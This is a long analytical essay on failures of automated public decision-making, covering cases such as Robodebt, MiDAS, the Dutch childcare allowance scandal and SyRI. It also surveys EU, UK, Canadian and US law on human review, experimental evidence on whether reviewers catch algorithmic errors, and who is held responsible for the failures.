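Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs, which the tax administration has paid since 2005. In 2004, the advisory division of the Council of State recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the tax administration would have to operate like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces much of what followed to that inflexibility.

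The main error was a rule that the inquiry calls "all or nothing". Suppose a mother received €9,600 for a year, passed all of it to a nursery, but failed to pay €300 of her own contribution. The administration set her allowance at zero and demanded the full €9,600 back, although it could have reduced the allowance slightly. A missing signature could have the same result. If officials thought her grossly negligent, they also refused her a personal payment plan, so she had to pay €400 a month for two years. If she could not, they could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

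No statute clearly required this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that officials should judge each case on its merits and could reduce the allowance in part, though he thought the stricter reading "arguable". The administration chose the strict reading and defended it before the Council of State, a high administrative court. Parents could appeal, but the court accepted that reading for most of a decade, until October 2019.

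Software helped officials choose whom to investigate. A self-learning model used several dozen indicators to compare new applications with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, and sent suspicious applications to staff to check. The Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory because one indicator used applicants' nationality. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, and kept acting against some groups after investigators had found no evidence against the agency.

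People adopted and applied the all-or-nothing rule, so it is misleading to say that an algorithm caused the scandal. But the model may have determined which families faced that rule, and the inquiry is weak evidence of how much this mattered because parliament had excluded risk profiles from its remit.

The administration labelled at least 10,000 people fraudsters, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021), and the compensation programme has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. The government pledged at least €30,000 to each family, then resigned in January 2021. Three years later, many families were still waiting for effective compensation. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple still trying to get their children back from foster care.

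### SyRI

The Dutch social affairs ministry used another system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication"), to combine records from different public bodies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI often comes up in discussions of the childcare allowance, but it was not used to pay or reclaim the allowance. Unlike Robodebt, it had a detailed legal basis, which parliament created in 2014.

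In the scoring system that The Hague District Court (2020) describes, each warning sign earned points, and rarer signs earned more. A total above a fixed cut-off produced a possible hit, which analysts checked for obvious errors before issuing a "risk report". Suppose the cut-off was ten and a woman had inherited her father's taxi firm. She might get six points because her bank balance had grown very fast in a year, and five for renting several garages and registering several vehicles. With eleven points, she could face an investigation.

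She would have had little chance to explain this. The indicators, the points and the cut-off were secret, and the law did not require anyone to tell her that a report existed. Investigators could use the report for up to 20 months, and the police could ask for it.

The court held in February 2020 that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link records, but it found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was accurate or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants. The court took the risk of discrimination seriously because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and not a self-learning system. The judges said they could not verify this because the state had refused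 to show them the model.

The ruling therefore contains no error rate and no count of people wrongly accused. The ministry had run only five projects under the legislation, and the claimants, mostly civil-rights groups, wanted to stop the system rather than recover money. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. Officials could not impose a penalty based on a report alone, but it was enough for the court that a report significantly affected someone's private life, so a government cannot avoid every legal limit by describing its software as advice.

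### Care at home in Arkansas and Idaho

In two American disputes, an error reduced people's care instead of creating a debt. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. From 2016, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. The change cut the help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

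The state argued that a formula would treat people more consistently than nurses did. That was a reasonable aim, but the people affected could not find out why their hours had changed. Lawsuits later exposed faults in the software, including one that failed to account properly for cerebral palsy and affected hundreds of people. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

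Idaho used a statistical formula to set annual care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state sent letters that gave no real reason, and at first it treated the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court upheld an order in 2015 that protected people from these cuts. The trial court held in 2016 that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy the Constitution, partly because the state had built it on poor data. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to develop a replacement.

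Neither dispute led to mass refunds like those in Australia. A court can restore someone's hours of care for the future, but it cannot give back six months spent without enough help to get out of bed. This is a strong reason to require agencies to explain a cut and give the person a chance to object before it takes effect.

### Notice and reasons under American law

American courts derive that requirement from the constitutional rule that government may not take property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare that someone already receives as a kind of property. It held that the government must give "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" and a hearing before stopping payments.

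The Court required less for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It allowed the government to stop them before a full hearing if it first gave the recipient reasons and a chance to answer in writing. It also told courts to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

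MiDAS did badly on all of these because the claimants were out of work, most of the computer's fraud findings did not survive review, and a letter with reasons would have cost very little. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Justia, 2019), a federal appeals court held that, if the claimants' allegations were true, the agency had violated a clearly established right to be heard before losing benefits or tax refunds. Two supervisors later won in the same case because the few remaining claimants had been offered several protections before they lost any benefits (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2023).

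Automation makes it cheaper to give citizens reasons for decisions. Hearings are expensive because they take up officials' time, but an automated system can issue reasons with every decision, even across a million cases, as long as its designers make it record them. An agency that has saved money by automating therefore has a weak case for claiming that it cannot afford to explain its decisions.

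The constitutional rule may protect people applying for a benefit less than people who lose one. Dana Ruiz, the warehouse worker, was applying when an AI system refused her first claim for disability benefits. The Supreme Court has never held that applicants have the same property right as existing recipients, though many lower courts have protected applicants. Ruiz would have a stronger case if the system had paid her for a year and then stopped.

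The Idaho ruling also means that notice is not always enough. Even if the state had printed its whole formula on every letter, and each family had known exactly how its budget was calculated, the budget would still have been arbitrary because the calculation was unreliable.

### Why the systems failed

The agencies had different legal powers and made different errors, but people on the receiving end met similar obstacles.

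| System | Problem with the legal basis | What people were told | Why it was hard to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | the law required actual fortnightly income | that their figures did not match | they needed old payslips |
| MiDAS | fraud required intent | often nothing they saw in time | the deadline had often passed |
| Dutch childcare allowance | the law did not clearly require full repayment | decisions were unclear | courts accepted the rule until 2019 |
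| SyRI | the statute breached the right to private life | nothing, as a rule | the scoring was secret |
| Arkansas care hours | officials had not properly announced the new rule | the new hours, without an adequate explanation | people could not see how the formula worked |
| Idaho care budgets | the formula was unreliable | the new budget, without a real reason | the state withheld the formula |

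The lack of legal authority did the most damage in Australia, because it made every debt based only on averaging invalid, however carefully staff handled it. An agency can also lose that authority after a system is running. In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on software that enforces jobseekers' obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to give officials discretion over whether to cancel payments, but nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling them automatically. The Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost payments unlawfully.

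Most of the agencies that demanded money also made people prove that they did not owe it. Asking people to explain a discrepancy can be reasonable, because an employee usually knows more about her working pattern than the state does, and tax offices do it routinely. But Robodebt's own arithmetic had often created the discrepancy. Tom's reports and the tax office's figure were both correct, and the department asked him to explain a conflict that it had created by dividing A$26,000 by 26.

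Poor notice made the reversed burden much worse. MiDAS treated a missed online message as an admission, so a failed delivery counted as proof of fraud. In April 2016 Michigan's auditor general said the agency needed to do more to tell people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Australia had a working appeal system, and people won their appeals, but those wins did not correct the program. A tribunal that cancels one debt does not normally order the department to recalculate 400,000 others, and the department did not change its method when it lost. When a program applies one formula to everyone, a mistake found in one appeal has already affected everyone else in the same position, whereas a human official's mistake may never recur. An appeal system for automated decisions therefore needs a way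 to correct the program after a successful challenge, and someone with a duty to do so.

An appeal is also of little use if the agency collects the money first. Michigan faced another class action for ordering workers to repay unemployment benefits before it had resolved their protests and appeals. The state agreed to a $55 million fund, and the court set a final hearing for March 2025, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). The dispute arose even though in 2015 Michigan had stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own.

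### How much applies to newer AI

Most of these systems used very little that anyone would now call AI. Robodebt relied on division and subtraction. MiDAS compared records and applied fixed rules, SyRI (if the state described it correctly) added up points, and the American care programmes used formulas. The Dutch tax administration's risk model learned from data, but it selected cases for staff to check and did not calculate the debts.

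A current language model might have avoided some of the errors. It could have read Tom's letter about losing his job, found that his employer's dates matched the fortnights he had reported, and closed the case. It could also have asked Michigan's claimants sensible questions instead of multiple-choice ones that invited them to admit fraud. But if the department had instructed the model to average Tom's income, it would have produced the same unlawful debt and explained it in a more persuasive letter.

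Newer AI would also make some faults harder to find. Income averaging is simple arithmetic, so tribunals could reject it without technical help. The error over cerebral palsy in Arkansas took a lawsuit to uncover, even though an expert could inspect the algorithm's written rules. If a language model undervalued the needs of people with cerebral palsy, there might be no single line of code to correct. Lawyers would have to compare its decisions across hundreds of similar people, and only the agency would have those records.

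These cases cannot show how often automation goes wrong, because they became well known for their failures. Finland and Germany automate large numbers of tax decisions, and the correct ones do not lead to public inquiries. The cases are better evidence of how long a bad system can last. Robodebt lasted more than four years and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule about ten, although officials, tribunals or the government's own lawyers had pointed out the problem early on.

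## Is human review enough to make an automated decision lawful?

Human review, which reformers usually propose after failures such as MiDAS, does not ensure that decisions are correct. When Michigan re-examined fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part, it still reversed 44% of them. Review also cannot make a decision lawful if the decision applies the wrong rule, as Robodebt's demands did.

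*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two legal roles for human review where the rule itself is sound. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and so whether special restrictions apply. It can also be a separate legal duty, for example when someone contests a computer's decision.

### A score can be the decision

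The European Union restricts automated decisions mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually need legal authorisation.

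In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for an agency to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked what data it held about her, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

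The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A national law that allows an exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result.

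As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it, but only as advice at a bank that often departs from it.

Suppose Nora Keller's German town has software score each application for a hardship grant from 0 to 100, and an official signs the letters. If officials refuse almost everyone who scores below 40, Nora can argue that the score determined the outcome. The town can reply that SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, and that the town, unlike the lender, can explain its own score. But it would be odd if an authority could avoid Article 22 by both scoring the applicants and deciding on their applications. SCHUFA also strengthens the argument, which the Dutch court left open in the SyRI case, that a risk report can be an automated decision. It does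 not settle the point, because a SyRI report could lead to an investigation but not directly to a refusal.

Nora would also be entitled to an explanation. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the firm responsible for the check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to show how different data would have changed the result, for instance by telling Nora that she would have scored 52 instead of 38 if the town had known about her shorter working hours. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

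Article 22 does nothing for Alder, the losing road builder, because it protects only natural persons.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let a computer alone make most kinds of significant decision, provided it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

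A stricter rule still applies to sensitive information such as health data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removes the existing right for all other decisions. A disability claim that depends on medical records therefore keeps the stronger protection, but a claim for help with rent may not.

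Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The test is easier for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not subject to the restriction on entirely automated ones if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the result. On that wording, the opportunity is enough even if the officer never uses it.

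For everyone else, the data protection regulator (the ICO) proposed a demanding standard in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making* (2026), the reviewer must see the decision before it is applied, have the power to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the relevant data. The review must happen in every case, because spot checks leave some decisions unexamined. *Arthrex* sets a much lower standard for American officials, who need only be able to review a patent ruling if they choose.

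The ICO had evidence that organisations misjudge their own practice. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, even though the tools often operated without meaningful human involvement. The final guidance may differ from the draft. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

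### What the AI Act requires

The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only "high-risk" systems. The Act does not require a human signature on every public algorithm, although people often claim it does. The rule is mainly about design. Suppliers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

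The Act comes closest to requiring human sign-off on each decision in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other uses, Article 14 would allow a system to issue decisions while trained staff monitor it. The GDPR might still forbid that, since both laws apply.

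artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists high-risk public uses, including deciding who gets essential benefits, evaluating evidence in criminal investigations, examining asylum and visa applications, and helping judges apply the law. It does not list public procurement, so software that scored Alder's bid for an EU city would normally fall outside the oversight rule, even for a €50 million contract.

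Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. In the Commission's examples, a program that only recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, just like one that decides. By contrast, the restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human really makes the decision.

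Narrow tools can be exempt. The Commission's examples include software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, as long as she reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition is sensible, but the review takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, under the transitional rule described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

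### Canada and the United States

Canada requires more human involvement when an automated decision could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 for federal departments, uses a questionnaire to sort systems into four levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, where the effects are short-lived and reversible, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, which weakens this safeguard.

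The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Instead, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which instructs agencies on their use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put safeguards in place, including testing, staff training, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for people who want to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. Like the SCHUFA ruling, the "principal basis" test depends on how much the decision relies on the output, not on who signed the letter. But a White House memorandum to agencies does not ordinarily give someone like Dana Ruiz a right she can enforce in court.

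### Do reviewers catch errors?

All these rules assume that a person with the right powers and training will notice when the software is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, tested that assumption by comparing what 41 policies require of reviewers with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and to blame front-line staff for the results. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they introduce a system.

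Some of that research came from an experiment that Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published in 2021. In it, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans, and some of them saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. Seeing the estimate changed both how well they predicted risk and how much weight they gave it. The change in weight made them more cautious about loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%, and it increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9%. A reviewer can therefore understand the advice correctly and still depart from the policy, because the law may require officials to weigh need or liberty against risk, and the estimate can change how they do so.

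Other experiments are more encouraging. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people follow advice more readily from an algorithm than from a human expert. The first two involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made them more alert to discrimination.

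Officials can also correct a system's errors in real work. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff could check the score against other information they had about the family.

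In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined in which of 1,891 cases a judge would see an algorithm's recommendation on bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. But the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, and so would a language model that the researchers tested on the same cases. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the finding about the judge is more likely to last than the finding about the language model.

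Language models make review harder in a new way because they give persuasive reasons along with an answer. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors could ignore the advice and had been taught that such systems make mistakes. The trial was small and did not involve officials, but a benefits clerk checking a medical claim would usually know less medicine than these doctors.

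The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

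That result is a problem for anyone who defends review only as a way to reduce errors, because only the software keeps improving. But accuracy is just one reason for review. Someone has to make the choices that a statute leaves to an official, and someone has to hear Nora when she says that the software has misunderstood her letter.

### Fifty-eight seconds a case

Even a capable reviewer needs enough time to check each case. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 cases a day and employs 20 people to check them. Each reviewer would have 500 cases in an eight-hour day, or about 58 seconds per case without a break. If a proper check takes ten minutes, those 20 people can check 960 cases a day, and the agency would need 209 reviewers to cover all 10,000.

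Hasty review can also produce more errors than no review. If the system gets 300 of its 10,000 daily cases wrong, reviewers spending under a minute on each case might catch half of these errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions. They would remove 150 errors and add 194, so the agency would make 344 mistakes a day instead of 300.

A sensible agency would concentrate review on the cases where an error does the most harm. If a fifth of the decisions are refusals and the reviewers check only those, they have almost five minutes for each, which may still be too short for a long medical file. The approvals would then be fully automated and would need their own legal basis.

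### When the decision is the human's own

If Nora's town keeps its software but wants an official to be the real decision-maker, the official has to consider the case before the refusal goes out. Like the staff in Allegheny County, she also needs something to check the score against, such as Nora's letter. Ideally, she should form her own view before she looks at the score. In experiments that Ujué Agudo and colleagues published in 2024, people judged less accurately when a computer gave them wrong advice before they gave their own opinion than when they gave their opinion first.

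She must then decide whether Nora is in serious hardship, as the law requires of the town. Checking that the software ran properly, or that its reasoning sounds sensible, does not answer that question. Making up her own mind also supplies the mental process that the majority in *Pintarich* could not find. She needs the authority to disagree with the software, so in practice her manager must not count every disagreement as lost time. A short note of her reasons would let a court check that she considered Nora's boiler.

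The town will want to prove that its reviews are real. The obvious measure is how often officials depart from the software, but a low rate may mean either that the officials are rubber-stamping or that the software is good. Courts have also treated this figure differently. In *SCHUFA*, near-total reliance on a score was part of the reason the court treated the score itself as the decision, while the US Supreme Court gave a low rejection rate little weight in *Consumers' Research*. A better test is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers find, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

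The ICO's draft would require this amount of attention in Britain, and the safest reading of Article 22 is that the EU requires it too. American constitutional law requires less. An authority that cannot carry out such reviews would do better to admit that its decisions are automated, obtain the legislation it needs, and have its reviewers focus on the cases of people who object.

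## Who is held responsible when an automated system misuses public power?

An unlawful decision can have four kinds of consequence, though a scandal may produce only some of them. A court can annul the decision. Parliament can question the minister responsible and perhaps force her to resign. The state, an official or a contractor may have to pay damages, and individuals may face discipline or prosecution.

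An AI system has no career, money or liberty to lose, so somebody else has to bear the political, financial or personal consequences of misusing public power. Engineers can correct the system or switch it off, but that does not punish it or deter the next one. Annulment is different because it applies to the decision rather than to whoever made it.

### Annulment without a culprit

A court can annul a decision because the authority lacked the power to make it or did not follow the rules, without finding that anyone was careless or dishonest. The Australian demand against Deanna Amato was invalid because an averaged income could not prove a debt, whatever the officials who chose that method had intended. A court could likewise set aside an AI system's refusal of Dana Ruiz's disability claim without deciding whether the agency, the supplier or the model was at fault. The agency would then have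 to decide her claim again.

Annulling a decision does little to repair the harm it has already done. In December 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. By then he had been falsely accused for almost ten months, and the annulment did not compensate him for that.

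### Resignation

The Dutch cabinet's resignation over the childcare allowance in January 2021 was the heaviest political penalty in any of these scandals, but the consequences for individuals were milder than a resignation suggests. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and led the next government.

Political penalties can also come after the people who were in charge have left. In Michigan, the governor began replacing the unemployment agency's leadership in 2021 after a public outcry, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The director who ran the agency for most of the period when MiDAS decided fraud cases on its own had left in January 2017.

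An AI minister could answer parliament's questions, but it would not fear dismissal. Deputies would have to hold whoever installed it responsible, as they can with Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, over Diella. A prime minister is harder to remove than a minister, though. Parliaments often settle a scandal by forcing out one minister, but if the only human responsible is the head of government, deputies have to bring down the whole government or let the matter drop.

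### Who pays damages?

Bauserman and other claimants sued the state of Michigan for damages. The state argued that its employment law already gave them remedies. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it. According to *Michigan*, a guide by the Institute for Justice, an American public-interest law firm, the court held in a separate opinion that governmental immunity is no defence.

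The majority also made the state liable for its agents' actions, even when they are not following official policy. A claimant harmed by an automated system therefore does not have to show which employee caused the error. Software is not an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person, but the officials who deploy it are agents.

The resulting $20 million settlement came from money the legislature had set aside in September 2022, as MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports. Taxpayers therefore paid for the agency's mistake. More than 3,000 people share the fund, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. That averages less than $6,700 each before any fees.

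Many other victims got nothing from it. Dwyer (2022) reported for Michigan Public that people were eligible only if the state first took money from them on or after 9 March 2015. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by then. The date apparently reflects a six-month deadline for suing the state, which had already excluded one of the original plaintiffs.

### Officials and contractors in court

A second group of claimants, led by Patti Cahoo, sued individual officials and two contractors under a federal civil rights statute. Officials in such cases can plead qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that the law had clearly established at the time.

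The appeals court denied the officials immunity in 2019 because the right to a hearing was already well established and the use of a computer made no difference. By 2023 the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four claimants remained, all of whom had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit granted the last two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly condemned that procedure, without deciding whether the procedure was constitutional.

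This rule tends to favour officials who try something new, because a new procedure is less likely to resemble one that a court has already ruled unlawful. The 2019 ruling limits that advantage. If a system cuts off someone's benefits without a hearing, the relevant precedents date from 1970, even if the software is new.

The contractors had less protection. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions had managed the project. FAST argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person" under the statute. Judge David Lawson replied by quoting the appeals court, "MiDAS did not create itself," in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

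CSG argued that the agency had made the final decisions. But the company had helped write the specification, which required software that could decide every type of issue without staff. It had also recommended spreading earnings evenly over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. CSG did advise the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that the inquiry was about fraud, but the agency ignored that advice. Lawson found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that wrongful fraud findings were a foreseeable result of CSG's work.

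FAST also claimed to have followed the agency's instructions in good faith, since no law at the time forbade automatic decisions. Lawson disagreed, because Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and he thought MiDAS was obviously not a representative. On that reading, an agency cannot give software a task that a statute assigns to the agency's representatives.

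In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the same court explained why private companies could be held liable for violating the Constitution, which normally binds only governments. The contractors' staff worked alongside state employees, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. A public contract alone would not have been enough. A developer that only licensed a language model to an agency would have a better chance of defeating this kind of claim.

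These rulings let the claims continue without deciding whether the companies were liable, and the claims were still pending in June 2023. By then the officials who had approved the system were no longer defendants.

### Discipline and prosecution

The Royal Commission into Robodebt referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed part of its 2023 report. They were five officials and Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not (NACC, 2026).

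The two officials were Mark Withnell, a former general manager at the Department of Human Services, and Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services (Kate Chaney, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The welfare body ACOSS (2026), which called the findings devastating for victims, noted that those cleared included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former department head.

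Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face a criminal trial as a result. In its executive summary, NACC explains that a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during the investigation, and that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both corruption findings were about deceiving other officials. The commission made no corruption finding against anyone for the central mistake, which was calculating debts by a method the law did not allow.

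Morrison's case shows how responsibility can stop below a minister. The commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to departmental shortcomings, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. He replied that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, especially on technical matters, as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports. The Greens complained in an article in The Point (2026) that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free".

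Morrison's argument has some force, because no minister can check every legal opinion. But a minister does not need technical expertise to ask why the cabinet proposal no longer included the February 2015 warning that the law would need to change. A minister who relied on an AI system's advice could make the same defence, and it would be stronger if nobody had recorded the doubts.

Twenty victims of the Dutch benefits scandal filed a criminal complaint against five current and former ministers, arguing that they had failed to stop the tax administration from extorting money and discriminating, according to the tax publisher Nextens. By March 2021 the complaint covered 87 victims and also named Rutte, the justice minister told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021). Dutch ministers stand trial for offences in office before the Supreme Court. According to Silvis,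 in *Aangifte tegen bewindspersonen in de Toeslagenaffaire*, the court's procurator general must immediately carry out any order to prosecute, but only the government or the lower house can give one. The decision therefore belongs to the ministers' colleagues and to a chamber where they usually have a majority. Neither appears to have given an order.

A complaint against the tax administration itself also failed. The public prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie (2021), declined to investigate after considering whether there was a reasonable suspicion of a crime and whether immunity would prevent a prosecution. In 2022 an appeals court found a reasonable suspicion of discrimination but ruled that the tax administration was immune as part of the state. According to the tax news site Taxence, the court thought the administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The immunity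 still extended to officials, who had reason to believe they were acting in the public interest. It would not have covered them if they had acted for their own gain.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. People are normally responsible only for what they could foresee and control. When a simple tool causes harm, its user or its maker usually meets that condition. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

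The usual answer is that the people who deploy the system are responsible. An agency that cannot predict what its software will do can decline to use it. If it uses the software anyway, someone has chosen to expose thousands of claimants to a risk that nobody understood, and that person can be held responsible for the choice even without having foreseen the particular error.

Others worry more that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In a benefits office, that would be the clerk who signs what the software recommends.

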